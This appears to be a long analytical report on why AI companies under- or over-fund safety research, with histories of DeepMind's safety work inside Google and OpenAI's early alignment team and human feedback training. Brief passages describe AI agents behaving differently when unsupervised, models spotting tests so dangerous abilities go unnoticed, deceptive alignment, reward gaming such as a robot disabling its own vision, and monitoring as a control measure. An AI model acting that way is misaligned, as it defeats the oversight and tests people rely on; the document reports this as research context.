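*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes reputation in its model of a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them to move faster. Developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but one caught skipping precautions gets nothing for that round. If skipping doubles a developer's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Ignoring the cost of the precautions and the prize for finishing, skipping them gives a larger expected share as long as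 the chance of getting caught is below 25%. So concern for reputation deters developers only from shortcuts that outsiders are fairly likely to discover.

Trout argues that companies face more market pressure to prevent accidents that injure their own customers than accidents that injure other people. A business that buys a chatbot will notice if it insults people, and may switch supplier. The same business has little reason to pay extra for research into whether a future model might escape its developer's control. AI companies can also share a reputation, so an AI accident as serious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage careful developers along with careless ones. This weakens each company's reason to be careful.

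In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model and other firms build products on it. The supplier invests in safety training and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then do further safety training before they compete for customers. If their products give dangerous advice or abusive replies, the firms bear the cost.

The firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer product takes customers from a rival. The supplier may spend too little, because its work improves every firm's product but it recovers only the share of that value it can win in fee negotiations. Suppose the supplier charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and must quadruple its safety data to double the data's value to the firms. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, the supplier will then collect only a quarter of the data that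 would be best for the industry. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model applies to work such as human feedback training, which pays for itself by improving the product, and hardly at all to long-term alignment research.

Published research gives some evidence of what companies choose to study. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' work had become concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once AI is in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or copyright. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to look for or publish findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators.

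A reluctance to publish bad news may explain some of the companies' neglect, but not all of it, because universities had no product to protect and still devoted only 6% of their papers to the same problems. Strauss and colleagues point out that independent researchers can't get the data they would need. The study also complicates the claim that commercial pressure holds back alignment research, because alignment, as the study broadly defines it, is one of the subjects that companies favour.

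### Who would have to give up compute

An executive who wants to give an alignment team more processors has to take them from other work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether they should come from serving customers or from capability research. The paper uses the same takeoff period but models a single company under a regulator. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety. The regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

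Taking compute from customers doesn't change the development schedule, but taking it from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Customers lose from that delay too, because they wait longer for better models and for the processors that capability research frees up when it finishes. Which choice does less harm depends on how many of those processors customers can use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute, only they should give up compute now. Otherwise, capability research should also contribute.

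When the compute comes from what customers would have used, safety's share can rise to 14.8% for the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of safety's compute at the start lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, this larger share, also used more heavily at the start, lowers it to 14%.

Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or capability research is much less certain. The threshold falls to 43% if customers value additional service almost as much as what they already have, and rises to 240% if its value drops off quickly. A threshold above 100% means that the compute should come from capability research however much customers use. The same holds when capability research already takes more than 64% of compute. Gan applies this to Anthropic's prospectus. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute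 spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to everything else in the later period. If most of that was capability research, extra safety compute should have come from there, but the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use.

Gan also cites Anthropic's figure that safety used about 6% of its research compute during one week of 2026. The worked example in the previous section assumed 3% for alignment experiments and tests together. Using 6% instead would raise the cost of alignment research, testing and misuse prevention from 2.5% to 3.8% of the company's spending in that example. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety.

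A regulator in this model weighs customers' losses against the risk to everyone. A company's managers, by contrast, have commercial reasons to protect the larger shares, because customers bring in revenue this quarter and capability research keeps the company competitive. They have no such reason to protect safety's 5% unless the work also improves the product.

### Early work and late work

A small safety budget in one year may be part of a sensible plan to spend more later. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without such systems to study. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that people who work on an existential risk closer in time to the danger can see it more clearly and waste less effort on problems that never arise.

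Experience has partly confirmed this. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can't always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which lets dangerous abilities go unnoticed. In 2016 a researcher could imagine a model that behaved well only when tested, but had no such model to experiment on.

This argument suits a company that wants to build more capable models anyway, since it makes capability research a condition of progress on safety. The argument could still be right, but one should check whether the company funded safety research once the models arrived, as it should have if executives were really waiting for something to study.

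The main reply is that some work takes years no matter how much a company spends on it. Suppose a method for supervising advanced systems requires five six-month experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. The work takes two and a half years, whether the company employs ten researchers or a thousand. A company that begins one year before it needs the method will complete two of the five. Training researchers also takes years. Ord himself thought that some tasks should be done early, including building a field and setting its direction.

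Gan's compute model strongly supports doing safety research early. Of the plans that take compute for this research from customers, the best starts by giving it more than a third of all compute, then lowers that share in steps to 5% by the midpoint of the capability scale. Safety knowledge gained at the start protects against every later danger, and customers lose less by giving up compute then because the company has fewer processors and weaker models to offer them.

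But the baseline assumes that lessons from early models apply fully to later ones, and that safety research doesn't become much more productive as models improve. People who favour waiting dispute both assumptions. Gan's timeline also starts when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. By then researchers have very capable models to study, so we can't infer from the result whether a company should have spent heavily on alignment in 2018.

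Another of Gan's results weakens a common reason for delay, that nobody yet knows which research will work. Gan tested a fixed division of compute, chosen in advance, under 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work did not also advance capabilities, the fixed division left the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice made with full knowledge. In the other three, the difference reached almost six points. At least in this model, a company loses little by committing compute before it knows how productive safety research will be, but it can lose much more by not knowing whether the research will also speed up the race.

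### Too few researchers, or problems too unclear to fund

Even a company that took the risk seriously and wanted to start early might have found little useful research to fund. In the formula for safety spending, this means a low value of k. Suppose each billion dollars cuts the remaining risk by only 5% instead of 39%, with the other numbers unchanged. The planner would then spend $32 billion, because the harm is large enough to justify even inefficient work. The company, which bears a tenth of the harm, would spend nothing. Poor incentives thus matter more when the problem is hard. An executive who says that a line of alignment research isn't worth funding may be right about the company's interests even if the benefit to everyone else would justify the cost.

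Alignment research is hard to manage because its problems are unclear. Bengio and colleagues explain that training objectives capture only part of what developers intend. Methods for explaining a model's internal workings rely on major simplifications and can mislead, and many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. A manager who hires fifty people to compare a model's answers can count the comparisons they make each week, but it is much harder to direct fifty people towards proving that a model has no hidden aims when researchers disagree about what would count as proof.

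A shortage of qualified people limits the industry more than it limits any one company. One developer can hire researchers away from a rival or a university by offering higher pay. If every developer does this while the number of qualified people stays the same, salaries rise and the amount of research hardly changes. The number of conference papers has grown, so any shortage since 2023 is probably of people who can lead a project.

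The companies may have helped to cause the shortage by spending too little on training in earlier years. Trout lists safety research among the things that competitive markets undersupply, because it has large upfront costs and its results benefit rivals who didn't pay for them. Training a researcher has the same drawback, since the researcher may leave for another company. If developers had paid for more doctoral students and junior posts in 2018, they would have had more experienced people to hire in 2023.

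### Telling the explanations apart

Competition has a separate row in the table below because a company racing its rivals can cut back on safety even if it would suffer all the harm itself.

| Explanation | Alignment spending should rise when | It should fall when | Work most likely to go short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears little of the harm | Courts, customers or the press can trace harm to the company | Outsiders bear more of the harm | Protection for people who aren't customers |
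| Competition | The company has a comfortable lead | A rival catches up or moves ahead | Anything that delays a release |
| Waiting for capable models | New models show a problem that researchers can study | Progress seems slower than expected | Long projects that needed an early start |
| Shortage of people or clear problems | Experienced researchers become available | Project leaders leave | Questions with no agreed test of success |

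When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, other developers learned that the technology had advanced and that they had a dangerous competitor. The advance gave companies that had been waiting for capable models a reason to do more alignment research, including work with no commercial use. But companies that felt they were falling behind had a reason to move people and processors to their next release. Some may have done both, spending more dollars on alignment research while giving it a smaller share of their compute.

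## DeepMind: safety research inside Google, 2010–2026

DeepMind's record on AI safety covers years both before and after ChatGPT put its owner, Google, under pressure. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Hassabis recalled in a Google DeepMind (2023) memo that many people at the time thought this was far-fetched and decades away. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. If DeepMind spent too little on alignment research, it was probably not because its founders lacked foresight, though Google's executives may have had less of it.

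### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind's leaders also secured a promise of an independent ethics board. Google never disclosed its members, and by later accounts it met only once, in 2015.

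For several years the founders tried to get something stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended long-running talks about giving DeepMind a separate legal structure. The founders had proposed, among other options, a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. TIME also describes a failed bid for more autonomy that year, after the laboratory had long operated with a high degree of independence from Google's headquarters in California.

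DeepMind had little bargaining power because it needed Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. An independent start-up with losses that large would have had to find new investors every year or two. Google had reason to refuse a structure that might leave it paying for research it could not control.

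Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a way that didn't depend on trust, but had learned from the failure to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be involved in decisions when a safety issue arose. He thought a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner (2026) quotes and disputes this remark in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, arguing that an executive involved in those decisions faces the same pressure with worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues, and that outsiders can't see what the executive did.

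### The first safety researchers

By 2016 DeepMind had a small group working on technical safety. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a typical paper by Jan Leike, Legg and colleagues, introduced eight simple environments, each a small grid on which a software agent moves to collect reward. The researchers also scored the agent on a second measure, hidden from it, that captured what they actually wanted.

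In one of these environments, the agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but the agent loses reward only when a supervisor is present. Both standard learning algorithms the researchers tried learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. This was a small-scale version of a problem developers now face with large models, which can behave differently when they detect a test.

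Such experiments used very little compute. Their main cost was a few researchers' salaries, which were small compared with the laboratory's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The group also worked with OpenAI on a 2017 paper about learning from human feedback.

Alignment research became more expensive when it turned to language models. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*, a recruitment post from before the merger with Google Brain, describes a plan for supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. In a debate, one model defends an answer and another attacks it, so that a human judge can rely on the attacker to point out errors. Cross-examination also lets a model probe how its opponent would have behaved if the exchange had gone differently, which makes a false story harder to keep up. The Scalable Alignment team's job was to work out how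 such methods would fit together. Testing them requires models that argue well, so this work could not have gone far in 2016 on any budget.

### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. Google DeepMind said the merger would speed up progress and help it develop more capable systems safely and responsibly. The new unit's most urgent task was to build Gemini, the family of models Google hoped would help it catch up.

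The merger also made the 2014 promise harder to keep. While DeepMind was a separate laboratory, Google could keep DeepMind's technology out of military contracts and still sell governments other software. Once DeepMind was building Gemini, keeping the promise meant keeping Google's most important AI product out of those contracts.

Google became more secretive at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who had long led Google's AI research, had told staff that February to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company replied that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. Rules like these mostly hold back capability research, which may explain the slight rise Finke measured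 in safety's share of Google DeepMind's publications.

Much less is public about compute. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google underperforms badly, the usual response is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". The engineer was talking about Gemini's delays in 2026 and did not mention safety research. But if the description is right, any group without a product could lose compute whenever Gemini fell behind.

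The safety researchers gave a more favourable account. In their recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, they said they had access to frontier models and "substantial amounts of compute", enough for work that would be hard to do outside a frontier developer. They had a reason to say so, since they were trying to attract applicants. Unlike OpenAI, Google also never pledged a fixed share of its compute to safety research, so there is no promise to check the claim against.

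### The safety organisation of 2024

Early in 2024 Google DeepMind set up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and kept her laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, its remit ranged from harmful medical advice and bias to AGI safety, which was given to a new team that joined the existing Scalable Alignment group. That April, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Google said this would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

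*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the part of the organisation that deals with existential risk. One half, AGI Alignment, included subteams for interpretability and supervising systems that are hard to check. The other half, Frontier Safety, worked on dangerous capabilities and the rules for handling them.

The team said it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing. In the comments on another copy of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member said that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible for the team's size, depending on where one drew the boundary. The two growth rates compound to about 90% growth, which implies a team of roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The count excluded staff who work on the safety of current products.

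The team grew while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. If the company had responded to competition by cutting alignment research, the team would have shrunk. The figures fit better with the idea that executives and researchers had been waiting for capable models to study. Governments were also starting to ask developers about extreme risks, and Britain hosted a first summit in November 2023. Still, the percentages describe a very small group. Adding about 20 people cost Google little, and the company may have increased its capability research by far more.

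The team's influence came largely through Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds protection. Google DeepMind periodically tests its models for signs that they are nearing such a level. If it finds them, it is supposed to tighten security around the model and limit what users can do with it. According to the recruitment post, the framework lets a team that is small by Google's standards set the whole company's approach to AGI safety. The post also calls the 2025 update the first such policy to address deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

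In April 2025 the researchers published a 145-page plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It concentrates on two dangers, people who misuse a model and models that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. Against the second danger it proposes two lines of defence:

- Developers should train the model to want the right things. Because people may not be able to judge its work unaided, they would use AI systems to help them find its mistakes, and then train it on a wide enough range of cases that its good behaviour carries over to new ones.
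- Developers should also assume that this training might fail. They would restrict what the model can reach, as they would for an employee they didn't trust, and have people or other models monitor what it does.

The plan assumes, among other things, that progress will be roughly continuous, with no sudden large jump in ability for a given increase in compute and research effort. If so, researchers can find problems in today's models and fix them before they become dangerous. The plan also favours measures that a developer could put in place quickly, because it considers it plausible that very capable systems will arrive by 2030. This is a reasoned case for doing much alignment research late, using the newest models. It gives less support to a company that waits and then doesn't let its safety researchers use those models, or releases them before the researchers have finished.

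### Late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a developer's description of a model's tests and limitations. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already carried out safety tests, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Google published a short model card on 16 April.

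Critics objected that the public could use the model throughout those three weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments that developers had made at a summit in Seoul the year before, including a commitment to be open about how they assess risks. Google said it was meeting those commitments.

The delay shows that Google was willing to let the model card wait, though not that it skipped any tests. Google loses users when it releases a model late, whereas a late model card draws some criticism, mostly from people who weren't deciding which chatbot to buy. The label "experimental" made the choice easier, because Google could compete for users before its own documentation rules applied. Google (2026) describes expert reviews before launch and an evaluation of whether a model's safeguards are adequate, but outsiders can judge those reviews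 only by what the company publishes.

### The Pentagon agreement and Turner's resignation

The promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use weakened in stages. In 2018 DeepMind and its founders signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. That year Google also adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, then dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract. On 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote, Google announced principles without those prohibitions, which loosened its rules about what customers might do with its models. On the same day it published the tougher version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which strengthened its rules about what a model might do on its own.

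In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Turner, who had spent more than two years on the company's AI safety team, had campaigned for months to prevent this. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to intervene and drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules.

The draft proposed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Two members would come from Google Cloud, the division that sells to governments. The body could delay a contract for at most ten days, and executives could overrule it. But a yearly report to all AI employees would show when they had overruled it, and nobody could dissolve the body without giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches. Turner designed these terms so that executives could not weaken the body as quietly as they had weakened the 2018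 principles.

According to Turner, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. They referred him to their subordinates, who liked it but said an answer would take months. He had received no assessment when Google signed the agreement, and he never got one. Turner learned of the signing from a group chat and left the company on 9 June 2026. The agreement says what the military should not do with Gemini, but he regards that wording as non-binding.

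Hassabis has defended work with governments as a way to help democratic values prevail, and has said that the company's principles had not changed. Turner himself reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so the company's internal checks can still stop some projects. He also concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse.

Turner's resignation bears on whether safety-minded employees could hold Google to a commitment that had become difficult to keep. He did not resign over money, staff or compute, so his departure is not evidence that Google underfunded alignment research. Google also faced other strong pressures. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms, and OpenAI and xAI had signed their own agreements. In May, London staff began seeking union recognition, which Nolan describes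 as an attempt to regain some leverage. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

### Moving the responsibility team

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. By then, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates. In a memo in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he would keep working with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that some employees saw the change as a further loss of independence.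 Google disputed this and said the unit would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Hassabis had chosen to rely on personal influence rather than a formal board, and such influence depends on the job a person holds. Dean, the other executive Turner had hoped would stop the Pentagon agreement, left Google the same day to start a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that outside a listed company, his team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

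Google's ownership gave DeepMind's safety researchers steadier funding than most start-ups could have offered. They never had to raise money, and their team grew through a difficult period for the company. But Google could drop each protection the founders had arranged, or wait for it to lapse, because the people with the best claim to enforce these protections now worked for Google. At least until 2024, this loss of independence did not visibly reduce the number of alignment researchers.

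Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). The alignment team's count of 30 to 50 people had excluded staff working on present-day safety, so the figure of 90 doesn't mean that the alignment team had grown.

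Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access. In 2024 Google had argued that responsibility teams should be close to where engineers build the models, but this move took one of those teams further away.

The timing, a few weeks after the leadership change, suggests internal politics more than new evidence about risk. Government policy is another possible explanation, because a company that expects officials to ask about weapons risks may want the staff who assess those risks to work closely with the staff who answer the questions. The effect on safety will depend on whether the team still gets unreleased models early enough to test them, and whether DeepMind has to wait for the team's findings before a launch.

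## OpenAI's first safety team and human feedback training, 2015–2022

Unlike DeepMind, which had a rich parent company to cover its losses, OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donors. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) argued that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and that the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The statement did not mention a safety team or funding for one. Over the next seven years, OpenAI assembled a group of alignment researchers, and their best-known method became part of ChatGPT.

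### Money pledged and money received

The founders announced commitments of $1 billion but expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk, who co-chaired the organisation with Sam Altman, had told the others to announce that figure. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published these numbers while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had a reason to play down his share. But TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* gives a similar total of $133.2 million through 2021, or about 13% of the pledge, based on tax filings.

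The donations were also unreliable. Musk suspended his quarterly payments in 2017, and in 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. OpenAI's main rivals also had cheaper compute, since many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). A general shortage of money limits both safety and capability research, so a small safety budget at OpenAI in these years is weak evidence that it neglected safety.

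### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

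Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance the state of the art. It expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". That condition suggests that even a sympathetic donor was unsure how much useful alignment work could be done in 2017.

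The grant, at $10 million a year, would have been about a fifth of what OpenAI raised in 2018. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected to this use of a safety donor's money. He argued that OpenAI presented short-term capability work as a way to reach safe superintelligence, and that this drew attention and resources away from groups working directly on alignment. He also expected those groups to find it harder to raise money later.

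Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave OpenAI's safety researchers an ally on the board but also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI as an outsider would.

### A research agenda

Amodei had helped to write the agenda for this kind of work before he joined OpenAI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

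- The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- If it earns its reward whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object.
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

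Even protecting the vase is difficult. An engineer could penalise the robot for every change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing things. The engineer could instead compare each outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely do nothing, so the engineer would have to define a harmless alternative for each situation.

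Amodei and colleagues avoided discussing superintelligence because they thought it could lead to speculation and imprecision. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments. Such problems made alignment research easier to fund, because a manager could see what a project would do and whether it had worked. The approach has critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases, focusing on what such technical frameworks do not adequately address.

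### Training a system on people's comparisons

Human feedback training began as an answer to the third problem, how to supervise work that people can't check often. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, a number that a program calculates. For some tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. A person could score the results instead, but training may take thousands of hours of experience, and the person would have to watch all of it.

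Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what the person would say. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system acts in a simulated world and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of video clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person marks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
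3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the comparisons so far.

The method turns choices into numbers with a formula like the one behind chess ratings. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards for two clips. The reward model assumes that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and trained several reward models so that people could focus on the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most.

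With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks without seeing the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the system outperform a standard algorithm that had the real score. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the system never got past the first level.

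The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The experiments with real people each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in compute. A small team could therefore do this research on a small budget.

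One of their tests also showed that the reward model learned just part of the goal when it received comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a system that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. People therefore have to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

Christiano saw the method as groundwork for techniques such as debate between models, which also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Most researchers he had spoken to before 2017 considered such training impractical. He tried it on language models in mid-2017, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also favoured debate, joined OpenAI that year. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models, and it finished its first human feedback project in 2019.

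OpenAI did not sell access to its language models until 2020. The safety team first expanded before then, when there was no product for it to improve, which counts against a purely commercial explanation of the team's growth.

### Paying for compute

By then OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would not pay for the compute they needed. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that its mission would take substantial resources and argued that it had to stay at the front of capability research to influence how AGI affected the world. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. In the race model described earlier, a developer that would gladly help the winner loses less by coming second, and so has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself when the promise applied, and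 the Charter reserved no share of the budget for safety research.

The founders agreed that they needed a great deal of money but disagreed about who should control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit company in autumn 2017, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes his message to them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

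In March 2019 OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable organisation were among its first investors, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*.

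Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than seven times what donors gave the nonprofit through 2021. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called even this "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI needed. The new money paid for larger models that safety researchers could study. Its investors would get a return only if OpenAI earned profits, so the company now had a financial reason to care whether its models did what customers asked.

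### InstructGPT

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, often failed to do so. Its training had taught it to continue text, and the likeliest continuation of a request isn't always an answer. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments. In March 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI's alignment team had trained it to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

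1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some by the contractors themselves.
2. For another 33,000 or so prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons at once. A reward model learned to predict these preferences.
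3. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts and adjusted itself to score better with the reward model. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the version that imitated people, since it might otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

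These results show that the small model was more useful for the requests customers sent, but they don't show that it knew more or could solve harder problems. Safety also improved only in some respects. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and it was more toxic when a user told it to be. Ouyang and colleagues suggest its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They had put helpfulness first during training and left the harder decisions about refusals for later.

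The extra training was cheap. The table gives compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day.

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Compute | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 60 | 1.6% |

The last two rows leave out failed experiments and the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues write that even with these included, the project cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. They concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. An executive with no interest in long-term risk could have approved the budget for that reason alone.

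Human feedback training made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". They warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, and they recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. They also admitted that work on current models did not directly address the problems of aligning systems beyond human ability.

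The InstructGPT project was far bigger than the 2017 experiments. Its paper had 20 authors, while the 2017 paper had six, three of them at DeepMind. The project also used contractors and OpenAI's largest language model. Commercial value probably explains part of this growth. Better models also explain part of it, because GPT-3 could learn from feedback that had done little to improve the weak language models of 2017. Both changes happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the project's growth which mattered more.

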